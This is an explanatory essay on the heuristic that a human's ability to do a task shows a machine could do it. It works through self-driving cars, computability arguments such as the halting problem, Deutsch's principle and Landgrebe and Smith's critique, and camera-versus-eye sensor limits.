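# "If a human can do it, a computer can": human ability as a guide to what AI could achieve

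## What the heuristic claims

"If a human can do it, a computer can" is a rule of thumb for judging what artificial intelligence (AI) could achieve. The reasoning is that a human doing a task proves the task is possible, so a machine could do it too. Driving is the best-known case. People drive with two eyes and a brain, without a laser scanner, so a car with cameras and a good enough computer should be able to drive too. Miller recounts in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that Tesla designed its self-driving cars on this reasoning and left out lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Its rival Waymo uses lidar and radar alongside cameras.

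In full, the inference has five steps:

1. Humans do the task with certain senses, limbs and a brain, at a certain reliability.
2. A computer can compute what the brain does between sensing and acting.
3. Engineers can give a machine senses and controls at least as good as the human ones.
4. So some program could do the task as reliably as humans do.
5. People can find that program with the data, computing power and methods available by a given date.

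Steps 1 to 4 are about what is possible, while step 5 is a forecast. A person can accept the first four without believing that the forecast will come true this century.

Step 1 is the observation that humans drive, which includes both a sober adult on a dry road at noon and a tired one on ice at two in the morning. People drive well, but with a known rate of fatal accidents. About a million people worldwide die in car accidents each year, according to the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Human drivers also use more than their eyes. They have ears, a sense of balance, hands that feel the wheel shake and a neck that turns, so reducing their equipment to "two eyes" slightly changes the argument.

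A driver's brain receives signals from the senses and sends signals to the muscles. Step 2 is the claim that a computer could reproduce the relation between the two closely enough to drive. Whether the computer would understand or feel anything is a separate question. The usual argument for step 2 is that brains are physical and computers can calculate what physical systems do. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects this argument and holds that artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) is impossible.

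Step 3 is about hardware. Driving makes the control side easy, since motors can turn a steering wheel and press a brake at least as quickly as a person can. Human eyes are harder to match, and Miller lists glare and darkness among the conditions in which cameras have difficulty. If a camera fails to record a pedestrian in dark clothes, no program can recover the pedestrian from its images. So step 3 can fail for a particular car even where step 2 is true.

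Step 4 follows from the first three, but it means only that at least one of the programs a computer could run drives as well as people do. It does not identify that program or imply that a computer could drive better than people. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says in AI Magazine (2025) that eight cameras and a silicon network should do dramatically better than a human. He may be right, but his claim needs further premises, such as that computers don't get tired or distracted.

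Step 5 moves from what could exist to what people will manage to build. Even Musk, who has no doubts about the first four steps, called self-driving "one of the hardest technical problems", according to Fox Business' *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*.

### Finding the program

Engineers now usually build such a program by training a neural network rather than writing it line by line. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training fits these weights to examples.

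Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA built a network of this kind for steering, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They trained it to turn the raw pixels from one front-facing camera into a steering command. Each training example paired a video frame with the command that a human driver gave at that moment. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) gives the command as 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius. The command is zero on a straight road, where the radius is infinite, and gets larger as the bend gets tighter.

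The network is a function f(x, w), where x is the image and w stands for all the weights. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so is the steering. The training procedure compares f(x, w) with the human's command y, makes a small change to each weight to shrink the gap, and repeats this over all the examples until the average gap is small. The engineers then fix the weights and give the network images from outside the training set. *DeepPicar* (2017), which describes these two phases, notes NVIDIA's report that the trained network steered modified cars on public roads without human intervention.

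Bojarski and colleagues found that the network learned to detect useful road features with the human steering angle as its only training signal, although nobody had programmed a definition of a lane marking. Competent drivers stay in their lane, so recordings of them contain few cases of recovering from a mistake. The engineers therefore added images that simulated a car off-centre or pointing the wrong way, and paired each with a steering command that would bring it back. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) traces the method of pairing road images with a human's steering to two earlier systems, ALVINN and DAVE. The first demonstrations date from the late 1980s.

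A trained network of this sort is a mapping from sensor readings to actions. Under step 2, a human driver is one too, though a far richer one that has memory and goals and can brake as well as steer. The NVIDIA network only steered. Step 4 implies that a program with the right behaviour exists, perhaps as a network with suitable weights. Step 5 adds that people can find it with the examples and computers they have. Step 4 could be true and step 5 false if suitable weights exist but no available collection of driving video would lead to them.

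### Possible, feasible, reliable

The phrase "existence proof" comes from mathematics, where it means showing that something exists without necessarily producing it. For example, x⁵ − x − 1 equals −1 when x is 1 and 29 when x is 2, and its graph has no breaks, so it must equal zero somewhere between 1 and 2. This shows that a solution exists but not its exact value. In AI, an existence proof is a single working example, which shows that something is possible but not how or when it could be built. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, calls the human brain the only existence proof known so far that general intelligence is possible. Strictly, the brain proves only that general intelligence is possible in a brain made of living cells, in a body, after years of upbringing. Steps 2 and 3 are needed to extend the conclusion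 to machines.

A task is possible in principle for machines if no law of physics, logic or information rules out a machine that does it. It is feasible by a date if a well-funded team could build such a machine by then with methods it could find, even if nobody sells one. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) likewise counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year if it chose to.

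Step 4 requires a machine to be reliable, which means that it fails no more often than the people who set the standard, across the conditions the task involves. Any claim that a machine can do a task assumes some success rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI models could complete software tasks that take human experts 30 minutes, with a success rate of 80%, and that performance fell as tasks got longer. Models have since completed much longer tasks, but the success rate matters as much as the length, and 80% would be too low for driving.

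The answers can differ widely even for one small task. In a 2014 comic strip that Willison (2024) revisits in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, a programmer is told that an app should check whether the user is in a national park, and she asks for a few hours. When she is told that it should also check whether the photo shows a bird, she asks for a research team and five years. Spotting birds by computer was certainly possible in principle in 2014, because people can do it at a glance from the same photo. By her estimate, it was not feasible within a month but might be by 2019. A first prototype might have been right nineteen times in twenty, which is accurate enough for sorting holiday pictures but not for a system that has to stop a wind turbine whenever an eagle approaches.

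Ten years later, Willison called the task trivially easy. The programmer's estimate was arguably out of date when the strip appeared, since *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* puts the breakthrough in object recognition at around 2012 or 2013. Over that decade the task became much more feasible and computers became much more reliable at it, but it had been possible all along.

### The broadest version

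Most uses of the heuristic concern one skill. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, applied it to all human skills in June 2025, when the University of Toronto awarded him an honorary degree (Kalvapalle, 2025). In the extracts that Shimabukuro (2025) published, Sutskever predicted that AI will one day do everything people can do. His reason was that "the brain is a biological computer", and he asked why a digital computer should not be able to do the same things. He added that AI could learn anything that he or anyone in the audience could learn. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* reports that he expects this in three, five, or maybe ten years.

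The remark about the brain supports the claim that a computer could do what a human can. It compresses steps 1 to 4 into a sentence and relies almost entirely on step 2. Sutskever said "will", which also assumes that people keep trying and that they can find the program. The remark doesn't support his forecast of three to ten years. If the brain is a biological computer now, it was one in 1950, when a ten-year forecast would have been badly wrong. He may have had good reasons for his dates, but they would have to come from the state of AI research.

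In *Ilya Sutskever*, a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he kept the two questions further apart. Patel asked how machines might come to learn as people do, from little data and with little supervision. Sutskever replied that the existence of people who learn this way is "a proof that it can be done". He added that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case "things might be more difficult". Machines could then still learn this way, but they would need more computation. Patel offered an even shorter version of the heuristic, that humans are possible and digital computers are possible, so one only needs to combine them. This version again leaves out step 2, which it needs because two things can each be possible while their combination is not.

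Hassabis takes the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, but he considers it an open empirical question whether larger versions of today's models will achieve it without further breakthroughs.

### Why a forecaster wants such a rule

Test scores are a poor guide to tasks that machines cannot yet do at all, because the score is zero whether success is a week away, a century away, or will never come. In a conversation that McDowell (2026) introduced, Hassabis told a Stanford audience about DeepMind's early attempt to teach a program the video game Pong from only the pixels on the screen. For somewhere between two and six months, the program lost every game 21–0. The money was running out, and Hassabis wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, then many points, and then whole games.

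The heuristic would have given the team a reason to keep working. People play Pong by looking at the screen, so the screen holds enough information to play well, and the string of zeros had to come from the method. Hassabis could not have used the heuristic to predict whether the money would last.

Expert opinion only partly fills the gap. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, a nearly equivalent question, researchers gave 2116. They also expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium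 Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* complains that the field has only one general principle about which tasks are easy for AI, and points out that nobody has tested it. The principle is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Yet the essay itself relies on the heuristic when it says that researchers like to work on skills such as playing soccer because "we know it's possible to teach AI these skills". The heuristic may be easier to defend than Moravec's principle because it is only about whether AI could do a task, not how difficult the task would be.

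Forecasters often define tasks by a human standard. When Grace (2016) asked the public for examples of things AI could not yet do, her starting list included transcribing accented speech as well as humans can and winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI has since reached the Olympiad standard. We know such tasks are possible because humans can already do them, but we don't have that assurance for an unsolved problem in mathematics.

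The heuristic applies only to tasks that people can do. Their success is evidence that a task is possible, but when they fail, they may just be too slow or forgetful, or the task may be impossible. For example, an unaided person can neither search the whole web nor predict stock prices. Computers can search the web in a fraction of a second, but predicting stock prices may be impossible for any machine because the information it would need may not exist.

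## Whether what a brain does can be computed

Step 2 is the claim that a computer can compute what the brain does between sensing and acting. This needs an argument because computers can't compute everything. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have known of precisely stated problems that no program can solve.

### What no program can do

A method is "effective", or mechanical, if it is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper and no insight, as in long division. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of instructions. The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. An ordinary computer can do anything a Turing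 machine can until it runs out of memory, so "computable" has come to mean computable by a Turing machine.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), recent writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis, which is about methods that a person could carry out by following instructions. Nobody drives by working through written instructions, so the thesis alone doesn't imply that a computer could do what a driver's brain does.

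The best-known problem that no program can solve is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, that takes the text of a program as input. D runs H to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text, and then does the opposite of what H's output says the program would do. If D is given its own text, it runs forever when H's output is "finishes" and finishes when the output is "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

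The proof works because H has to be right about every possible program. For any fixed list of a million programs, some table of a million answers is correct, and a computer can look up answers in a table.

### The argument from physics

The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed a principle about physical systems in place of pencil-and-paper methods. It is now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle: a universal computer, meaning one machine that can run any program, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A simulation is perfect in Deutsch's sense if nobody could tell the computer from the system by preparing both in the same way and comparing the results. With this principle, the argument for step 2 is short:

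- The brain is a finite physical system.
- A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
- So a universal computer can reproduce the brain's responses to whatever the senses deliver.

Deutsch pointed out that an ordinary Turing machine doesn't strictly satisfy the principle. Quantities in classical physics vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than a Turing machine has possible inputs, and the machine can only approximate the system. He therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, a limited number of distinguishable states). If the physics of black holes is right, everything that fits inside a closed surface is such a system. His quantum computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, so it still can't solve the halting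 problem.

Approximation is probably enough for step 2. Turing (1950) considered the objection that nerve impulses vary continuously and that a small error in the size of one can make a large difference to the next. He agreed that a digital machine could not predict the exact result. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value the analyser would give for pi, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an observer would have great difficulty telling the two machines apart. Similarly, a driving program has to brake as some competent driver might, but it doesn't have to predict the millisecond at which a particular person would brake.

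The principle is a claim about nature that physics could overturn. Deutsch compared it to the conservation of energy, which nobody can test directly but which physicists trust because their well-tested theories obey it. He saw nothing contradictory in a physical device that computes a non-computable function, and wrote that the question of whether nature obeys the principle "must remain open". Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak discuss one narrower version, from the logician Robin Gandy, which covers only physical assemblies that are deterministic and change in discrete steps. But a non-computable process found in nature would refute step 2 only if neurons used it and it affected what people do.

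In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch wrote that he and most researchers in quantum computation find it implausible that the brain owes its abilities to quantum computing or to unknown physics beyond it. He concluded that artificial general intelligence must be possible, given enough time and memory. He also wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming such a machine than Turing would have been. His view of the field has dated badly, but he was certain about step 2 for every human ability while seeing no sign of step 5, which shows how different the two questions are.

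### Disabilities, rules and skill

Turing also collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X was something such as being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, or doing something really new. He noticed that people seldom gave reasons, and suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had met, each of which did one narrow job. He likened them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought that many of the machines' limits came from their small memories, since even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare until shortly before he wrote.

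This reply removes a bad reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that any particular X is possible. Machines can now do some of the items, at least in a modest form. NVIDIA's steering network, for example, learned from examples of human driving. Other items, such as enjoying strawberries, are about what a machine would feel, which doesn't affect whether it can drive.

Another objection in Turing's paper is that people are not machines because nobody can write down rules for what a person should do in every situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but a faulty signal might show both at once. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause some new difficulty later. Turing agreed that no set of rules would cover everything, but he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a body.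 The objection's conclusion doesn't follow, because a driver without a complete set of rules may still be a physical system that obeys laws, and step 2 requires only the laws.

Turing thought that observers could not establish that there are no such laws, however long they watched people. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester, using 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. The program was entirely lawful and computable, but this was not apparent from its replies.

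The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based one of his criticisms of AI research on this point about rules. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, recounts in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that Dreyfus thought human skill depends on a largely unconscious grasp of the whole situation, which explicit logical rules can't capture. Rapaport concedes that Dreyfus may have been right about the programs of his day, which applied logical rules that programmers had written. But neural networks acquire skills that neither they nor their programmers can put into words, as NVIDIA's network did with lane markings. Such a network does follow rules, in the form of the arithmetic in each layer, but these are closer to Turing's laws of behaviour than to his rules of conduct. Dreyfus had good grounds for doubting that people could write out the rules for driving, but those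 grounds don't show that a computer couldn't drive.

### Gödel's theorem

The Lucas-Penrose argument is meant to show that human minds can do something no computer can. It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. For a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that in effect reads "G has no proof in this system". If G were false, it would have a proof, and the system would prove a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, G is true and the system can't prove it.

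The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that every computer that does arithmetic is a formal system, so each has its own G that it can't prove, while a human can see that this G is true. He concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989.

The argument's weak point is its claim that a human can see that G is true. G is true if the system is consistent, and nobody could tell whether a program as complicated as a brain was consistent. Turing answered a version of the argument in 1950. He observed that people often give wrong answers too, and that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He also noted that a person who outdoes one machine hasn't outdone them all, since another might be cleverer. Rapaport adds that a second computer could establish the first one's G, and reports that most logicians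 think Lucas and Penrose are wrong. Even if they were right, the ability in question is recognizing certain truths about formal systems, which driving doesn't require.

Rapaport also discusses a mathematical ability that is closer to driving. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist, asks people to imagine slicing one corner off a solid with flat faces and say how the numbers of corners, edges and faces change. (A cube goes from 8, 12 and 6 to 10, 15 and 7.) He argues that digital computers can't replicate the kind of spatial insight people use here. Rapaport's reply, like step 2, is about results. He says computers don't need to replicate the insight, and the brain may not work like a computer at all, as long as a computer can get the same results in some other way.

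### Complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the most developed recent case against step 2. They accept that the mind is physical, but they distinguish "logic systems", which explicit equations can describe, from "complex systems", which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, depend on context and have no fixed set of possible states. In their view, a brain in its environment is a complex system. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and they argue that nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system. They conclude that no amount of computing power will reproduce what a brain does.

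The central technical claim in the case is that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one instance for a long time gives the same average as looking at many instances at once. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it ten thousand times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do ten thousand people who roll it once each. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But over many rounds, a single player will win about as often as he loses, and a win and a loss together multiply his money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but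 the typical player has about 52 cents and a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money.

Machine learning depends on averages of this sort. Engineers measure a network's average error on examples they have collected and use it to estimate the error on future cases. The estimate is sound if old and new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the distribution never stays the same for human behaviour and its surroundings, so a low error in training does not guarantee a low error on future cases.

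They are right about the guarantee, but human learners don't have one either and still drive on roads their instructors never saw. The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to compute, since a few lines of code simulate it. A player can even do well without predicting the coin. If he stakes a quarter of his money each round, his total is multiplied by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss, so he gains about 0.6% a round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. But then non-ergodicity alone can't be the obstacle for computers, and the case has to rest on the other features of complex systems.

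They raise three points against the argument from Deutsch's principle. One is that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics, which they think modern physics doesn't support because its models are incomplete and mostly fit idealised settings. Deutsch also called the principle empirical and the question open, so they and Deutsch disagree about how strongly known physics supports it. Anyone who rests step 2 on the principle should treat it as a well-supported physical hypothesis, which is less certain than a theorem.

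Landgrebe and Smith next argue that the argument shows only that a computer could simulate a brain given its equations and its exact starting state. Specifying these would mean describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the environment that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with, and nobody can measure that. They deny that people can ever obtain the model, but say explicitly that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known".

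This concedes most of step 2. If the behaviour is computable once known, then a program that produces it exists in the sense of step 4, and their objection is that nobody will find it. In terms of the five steps, they hold that step 5 is false for every date. They treat the mathematics of neural networks similarly. A well-known theorem states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right weights, that real situations have no fixed bounds, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. Their remark about training is the gap between steps 4 and 5 again. (A published proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable concerns this gap too.)

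Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would follow only one path of a non-ergodic process. This is true, but a driver's brain doesn't predict the environment in that sense either. A perfect copy of a good driver would be as surprised by a swerving cyclist as the original, and would respond equally well. Landgrebe and Smith grant that brains respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. So a finite physical object can cope with an unpredictable world without an adequate mathematical model of it. They would answer that the brain can do so because it is a complex system, but that assumes that only complex systems can cope, which is the point in dispute.

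### Good enough for the task

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book, Rapaport (2024) separates two meanings of "cannot". The epistemic "cannot" means that no currently known mathematics can model a complex system, while the logical one means that no mathematics ever could. He finds that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical "cannot" but give evidence for the epistemic one. Physicists before Newton and Leibniz, for example, had no calculus and might have concluded that planetary motion was beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and answer that a large enough revolution in mathematics is impossible, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He argues that showing something is non-computable requires a proof like the one for the halting problem,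 and that they don't offer one.

His standard may be too strict. In *Will AI Succeed?* he notes that cognition is an informal notion, and that nobody can give a mathematical proof about an informal notion until someone has made it precise. If nobody could prove that cognition is non-computable, the lack of a proof is weak evidence that it is computable. Evidence of non-computability could also come from physics, since, as Deutsch allowed, physicists might discover a process that no computer can simulate. They have not established any such process in neurons, which is a better reason to accept step 2 than the lack of a proof.

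In his other argument, which bears more directly on driving, Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system (copying its inner workings in detail) from simulating it (producing the same outputs by any method). Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their book that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which they consider unattainable where complex systems are involved. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have that reliability either. Automated cars might cause new kinds of accident, but he would judge them by whether the total number of serious accidents falls, without requiring it to reach zero. Landgrebe and Smith may not be demanding perfection, since they accept that mathematics can model complex systems "partially, approximately, and for limited purposes". But driving is a limited purpose, so a partial model might be enough for it.

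Strict non-computability is no obstacle to computer driving. A car's cameras deliver a finite number of pixels, each with a finite number of brightness levels, and every trip ends, so there are finitely many possible sequences of images. A table could list an acceptable response to each, just as a table could hold the answers for a million programs. If the images don't contain enough information to drive by, the argument fails at step 3.

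No one could build the table, because even a single black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. An atom-by-atom simulation of a brain would be far too slow. For driving, step 2 requires a program compact enough to fit in a car and fast enough to brake in time. Deutsch's principle doesn't show that such a program exists, because it allows unlimited time and memory. The evidence has to come from programs that already do parts of the job, such as the network that steered NVIDIA's cars, and from how much of a brain's activity driving doesn't require. For example, a driving program doesn't need to reproduce a person's memories of school or taste in music.

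The claim that computers can do "everything humans can do" requires much more than the claim about driving. A single human ability that no practical program could match, whether mathematical insight, conversation or something nobody has thought to test, would refute the broader claim without refuting the one about driving. The two are not wholly separate, though, because driving occasionally draws on general abilities, as when a police officer waves cars through a red light or a stranger shouts that the bridge ahead is out. Driving therefore requires less of step 2 if the car may pull over and wait in a situation like Turing's faulty traffic light than if it must always carry on.

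## Whether a machine's sensors and controls are good enough

A table of responses to camera images could drive a car only if the images contained enough information to choose the right response. Step 3 is the claim that engineers can provide that information and controls good enough to act on it. The controls are the easy part in a car, so the dispute is almost entirely about sensors.

### The information limit

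Suppose two situations need different actions but produce the same sensor reading. A program receives only the reading, so it can't respond to the difference, and a bigger network or more training won't change that.

Glare can hide an obstacle from a camera. A camera records the brightness of each pixel as a number, say from 0 to 255, and anything brighter than the top of its range comes out as 255. Say a car is heading into a low sun, and its camera's range ends at 1,000 units of brightness. If the sky ahead has a brightness of 5,000 and the side of a white lorry across the road has a brightness of 3,000, the camera records both as 255, so that part of the image is the same whether or not the lorry is there.

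Information theory makes the point exact. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a program learns about the world only through its sensors, then

I(world; action) ≤ I(world; reading)

By the data processing inequality, processing a sensor reading can lose information about the world but can't add any. If a lorry is ahead half the time, knowing whether it is there takes one bit of information. A clear image provides that bit. If glare saturates the image on a tenth of approaches, leaving no information about the lorry, the readings carry 0.9 bits on average. A program that has to choose between braking and carrying on can be right at most 95% of the time, because it can only guess in the glare.

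In practice a car can often avoid this problem. The "reading" includes everything the sensors have sent so far, so a frame from two seconds earlier or a second camera with a shorter exposure might show the lorry. The program can also treat a block of 255s as a sign of glare and slow down, which is acceptable whether or not the lorry is there. Miller writes that human drivers typically do this and that camera-only cars should too, while a car with lidar can keep its speed. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is a worse case, because the image may look just like one of an empty road, and the program would then have no sign that it should slow down.

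Even if sensors supply enough information for a task, a practical program may not be able to use it. An encrypted photograph of the road contains as much information as the original, but no practical program could use it to drive without the key.

It is also hard to tell from a crash whether the information was missing from the sensor data. Miller recounts that Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit the sides of white lorries in 2016 and 2019, and that investigators found the vision systems had failed to detect the lorries against a bright sky. Glare may have erased the lorries from the images, or the images may have held a faint edge that a person would have noticed and the program missed. The same uncertainty applies to the crashes in glare, fog and dust that US regulators began investigating in 2024.

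### What a human driver proves

A good driver's actions depend closely on what is on the road. By the data processing inequality, the driver's senses must deliver at least as much information about the road as those actions contain. The inequality doesn't guarantee that this information can be extracted quickly enough to use, as the encrypted photograph shows, but human driving proves that a brain can do it.

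Human drivers rely on a great deal of knowledge as well as their senses. When a ball rolls out between two parked cars, the driver sees no child but knows that one may follow. So human success shows only that human senses are enough for someone with that kind of knowledge to drive as reliably as people do, and people sometimes crash in glare.

A human's ability to do a task doesn't prove that a machine with worse sensors could do it. Someone who drives well through a clean windscreen may not manage through a frosted one. But worse sensors might still be good enough, since human senses provide more information than driving requires. For example, deaf people and people with one eye can drive.

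Human driving would prove that a computer could drive using cameras if the computer could work out from their images everything a driver would have sensed. No car's cameras are that good in every respect, so they have to be compared with human senses one property at a time.

### Eyes and cameras

A person with 20/20 vision can make out details about one sixtieth of a degree across, so a camera needs roughly 60 pixels per degree to match. To find a camera's figure, divide the width of its image in pixels by its horizontal field of view. In the common 4:3 shape, a 1.2-megapixel image is 1,280 pixels wide and a 5-megapixel image is 2,592 pixels wide. The lens matters as much as the sensor:

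| Field of view | 1.2 megapixels | 5 megapixels |
|---|---|---|
| 35° (long range) | 37 pixels per degree | 74 pixels per degree |
| 50° (general forward view) | 26 | 52 |
| 120° (wide angle) | 11 | 22 |

These figures are averages, since real lenses don't spread pixels evenly, and blur removes some of the detail. At 100 metres, a pedestrian half a metre wide spans about 0.29 degrees. That is 17 pixels at human sharpness, 7 pixels for the 1.2-megapixel camera with the 50-degree lens, and 3 for the same camera with the wide-angle lens. Most US states license drivers with 20/40 vision, which corresponds to 30 pixels per degree. The 1.2-megapixel camera meets that standard only with the long-range lens, while the 5-megapixel camera meets it with every lens except the wide-angle one.

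Enderle's *The Blind Leading the Blind* reports a harsher estimate from John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo. He thinks Tesla's eight 5-megapixel cameras have the equivalent of 20/60 or 20/70 vision because they spread their pixels over the full circle around the car. That acuity corresponds to 17 to 20 pixels per degree, about what a 5-megapixel camera delivers through a lens of 130 to 150 degrees. The estimate is reasonable for a very wide lens but too low for a forward camera with a narrow one. Miller says Tesla's current cars have three forward cameras with different focal lengths.

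People see sharply only in the central couple of degrees of their visual field, so they move their eyes several times a second to cover the rest of the scene, and they turn their heads at junctions. A fixed camera can't do this, so engineers combine cameras with different lenses. According to Miller, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns equipped his self-driving Mercedes sedans in the 1990s with one pair of wide-angle cameras and one pair of telephoto cameras, and their software concentrated its limited computing power on the regions that mattered most.

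Eyes and cameras are harder to compare on brightness. The eye works over a range of more than a billion to one, from starlight to sunlight, but it needs up to half an hour to adapt fully to the dark, and its range within a single scene is much smaller. Makers of image sensors for cars commonly quote a range of about 120 decibels, or a million to one, for a single image. By these figures, a good car camera isn't obviously worse than an eye in a scene with both sun and shade. But a driver can also squint, lower the visor or move their head, which a camera bolted to the car can't do.

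At night the eye has a clearer advantage. It has cone cells for colour in daylight and rod cells for dim light, and Miller writes that cameras still can't match it in the dark. A camera can collect more light with a longer exposure, but a car at 30 metres per second moves a metre in a thirtieth of a second, so nearby objects blur.

Eight cameras can cover every direction at once and don't tire, while a driver checking a mirror isn't looking at the road. Lidar measures distance directly, but eyes and cameras both have to infer it, for example by comparing two views or tracking how things shift as the car moves. In Miller's example, a car comes over a hill and there is a stopped vehicle ahead. Lidar detects it at once, while a camera-only system needs more time to estimate the distance and may brake too late. This is a good argument for lidar, but it doesn't show that cameras are worse than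 eyes, since human drivers don't have lidar either.

A car with good cameras is better than a driver in some respects and worse in others. Whether its weaknesses matter probably depends on the conditions, and darkness and low sun are the most doubtful.

### Easier and harder than the human task

If human-level AI is close, why can't cars drive themselves everywhere yet? On the forum LessWrong, a user called jimrandomh answered that neither of the leading companies had given its AI the same task that humans do. Waymo had made the task easier by giving its cars laser rangefinders, while Tesla had made it harder by using 1.2-megapixel cameras until just before the post. jimrandomh described these cameras as black and white, and compared using them to driving with poor eyesight and no glasses. The post concluded that Tesla's difficulties were probably not caused by its neural networks and were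 little evidence about the state of AI.

A Waymo car that drives as reliably as people do confirms the heuristic's conclusion, which is only that a machine could do the task. Lidar makes the task easier, but step 3 allows the machine better senses than a person has. The point about Waymo is still correct for camera-only driving, because a car that drives well with lidar doesn't prove that it could drive well without it.

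The point about Tesla holds only if the old cameras caused most of the failures. The pixel counts make this plausible for failures involving distant objects in the wider views, but not for those where a car misjudges a junction that its cameras show clearly.

Another user in the thread had a different explanation, which was that self-driving companies were still assembling their systems from special-purpose modules and hand-written rules, while the most impressive AI came from training one large network end to end. The user thought companies did this partly out of habit and partly because they needed extreme reliability, which made end-to-end training frightening. The user had made bets that cars would reach human-level driving once companies switched. Another reply pointed out that Tesla already used one large network for most of its vision and kept smaller modules for planning the car's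 path, which the writer considered the easier part.

Both explanations may be partly right. Tesla has since moved to better cameras and to end-to-end training, so we can't tell from the improvement in its cars which change mattered more. To separate their effects, one would have to keep the cameras and replace the software with something known to drive well enough, such as a person.

### The teleoperation test

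In teleoperation, a person takes the place of a machine's software, operating the machine remotely through its own sensors and controls. If the person can do the task, the sensors provide enough information and the controls are good enough, so the machine lacks only software. This is a controlled version of the heuristic. The ordinary version compares a person with eyes and hands to a machine with cameras and motors, while teleoperation keeps the machine the same and changes only what operates it.

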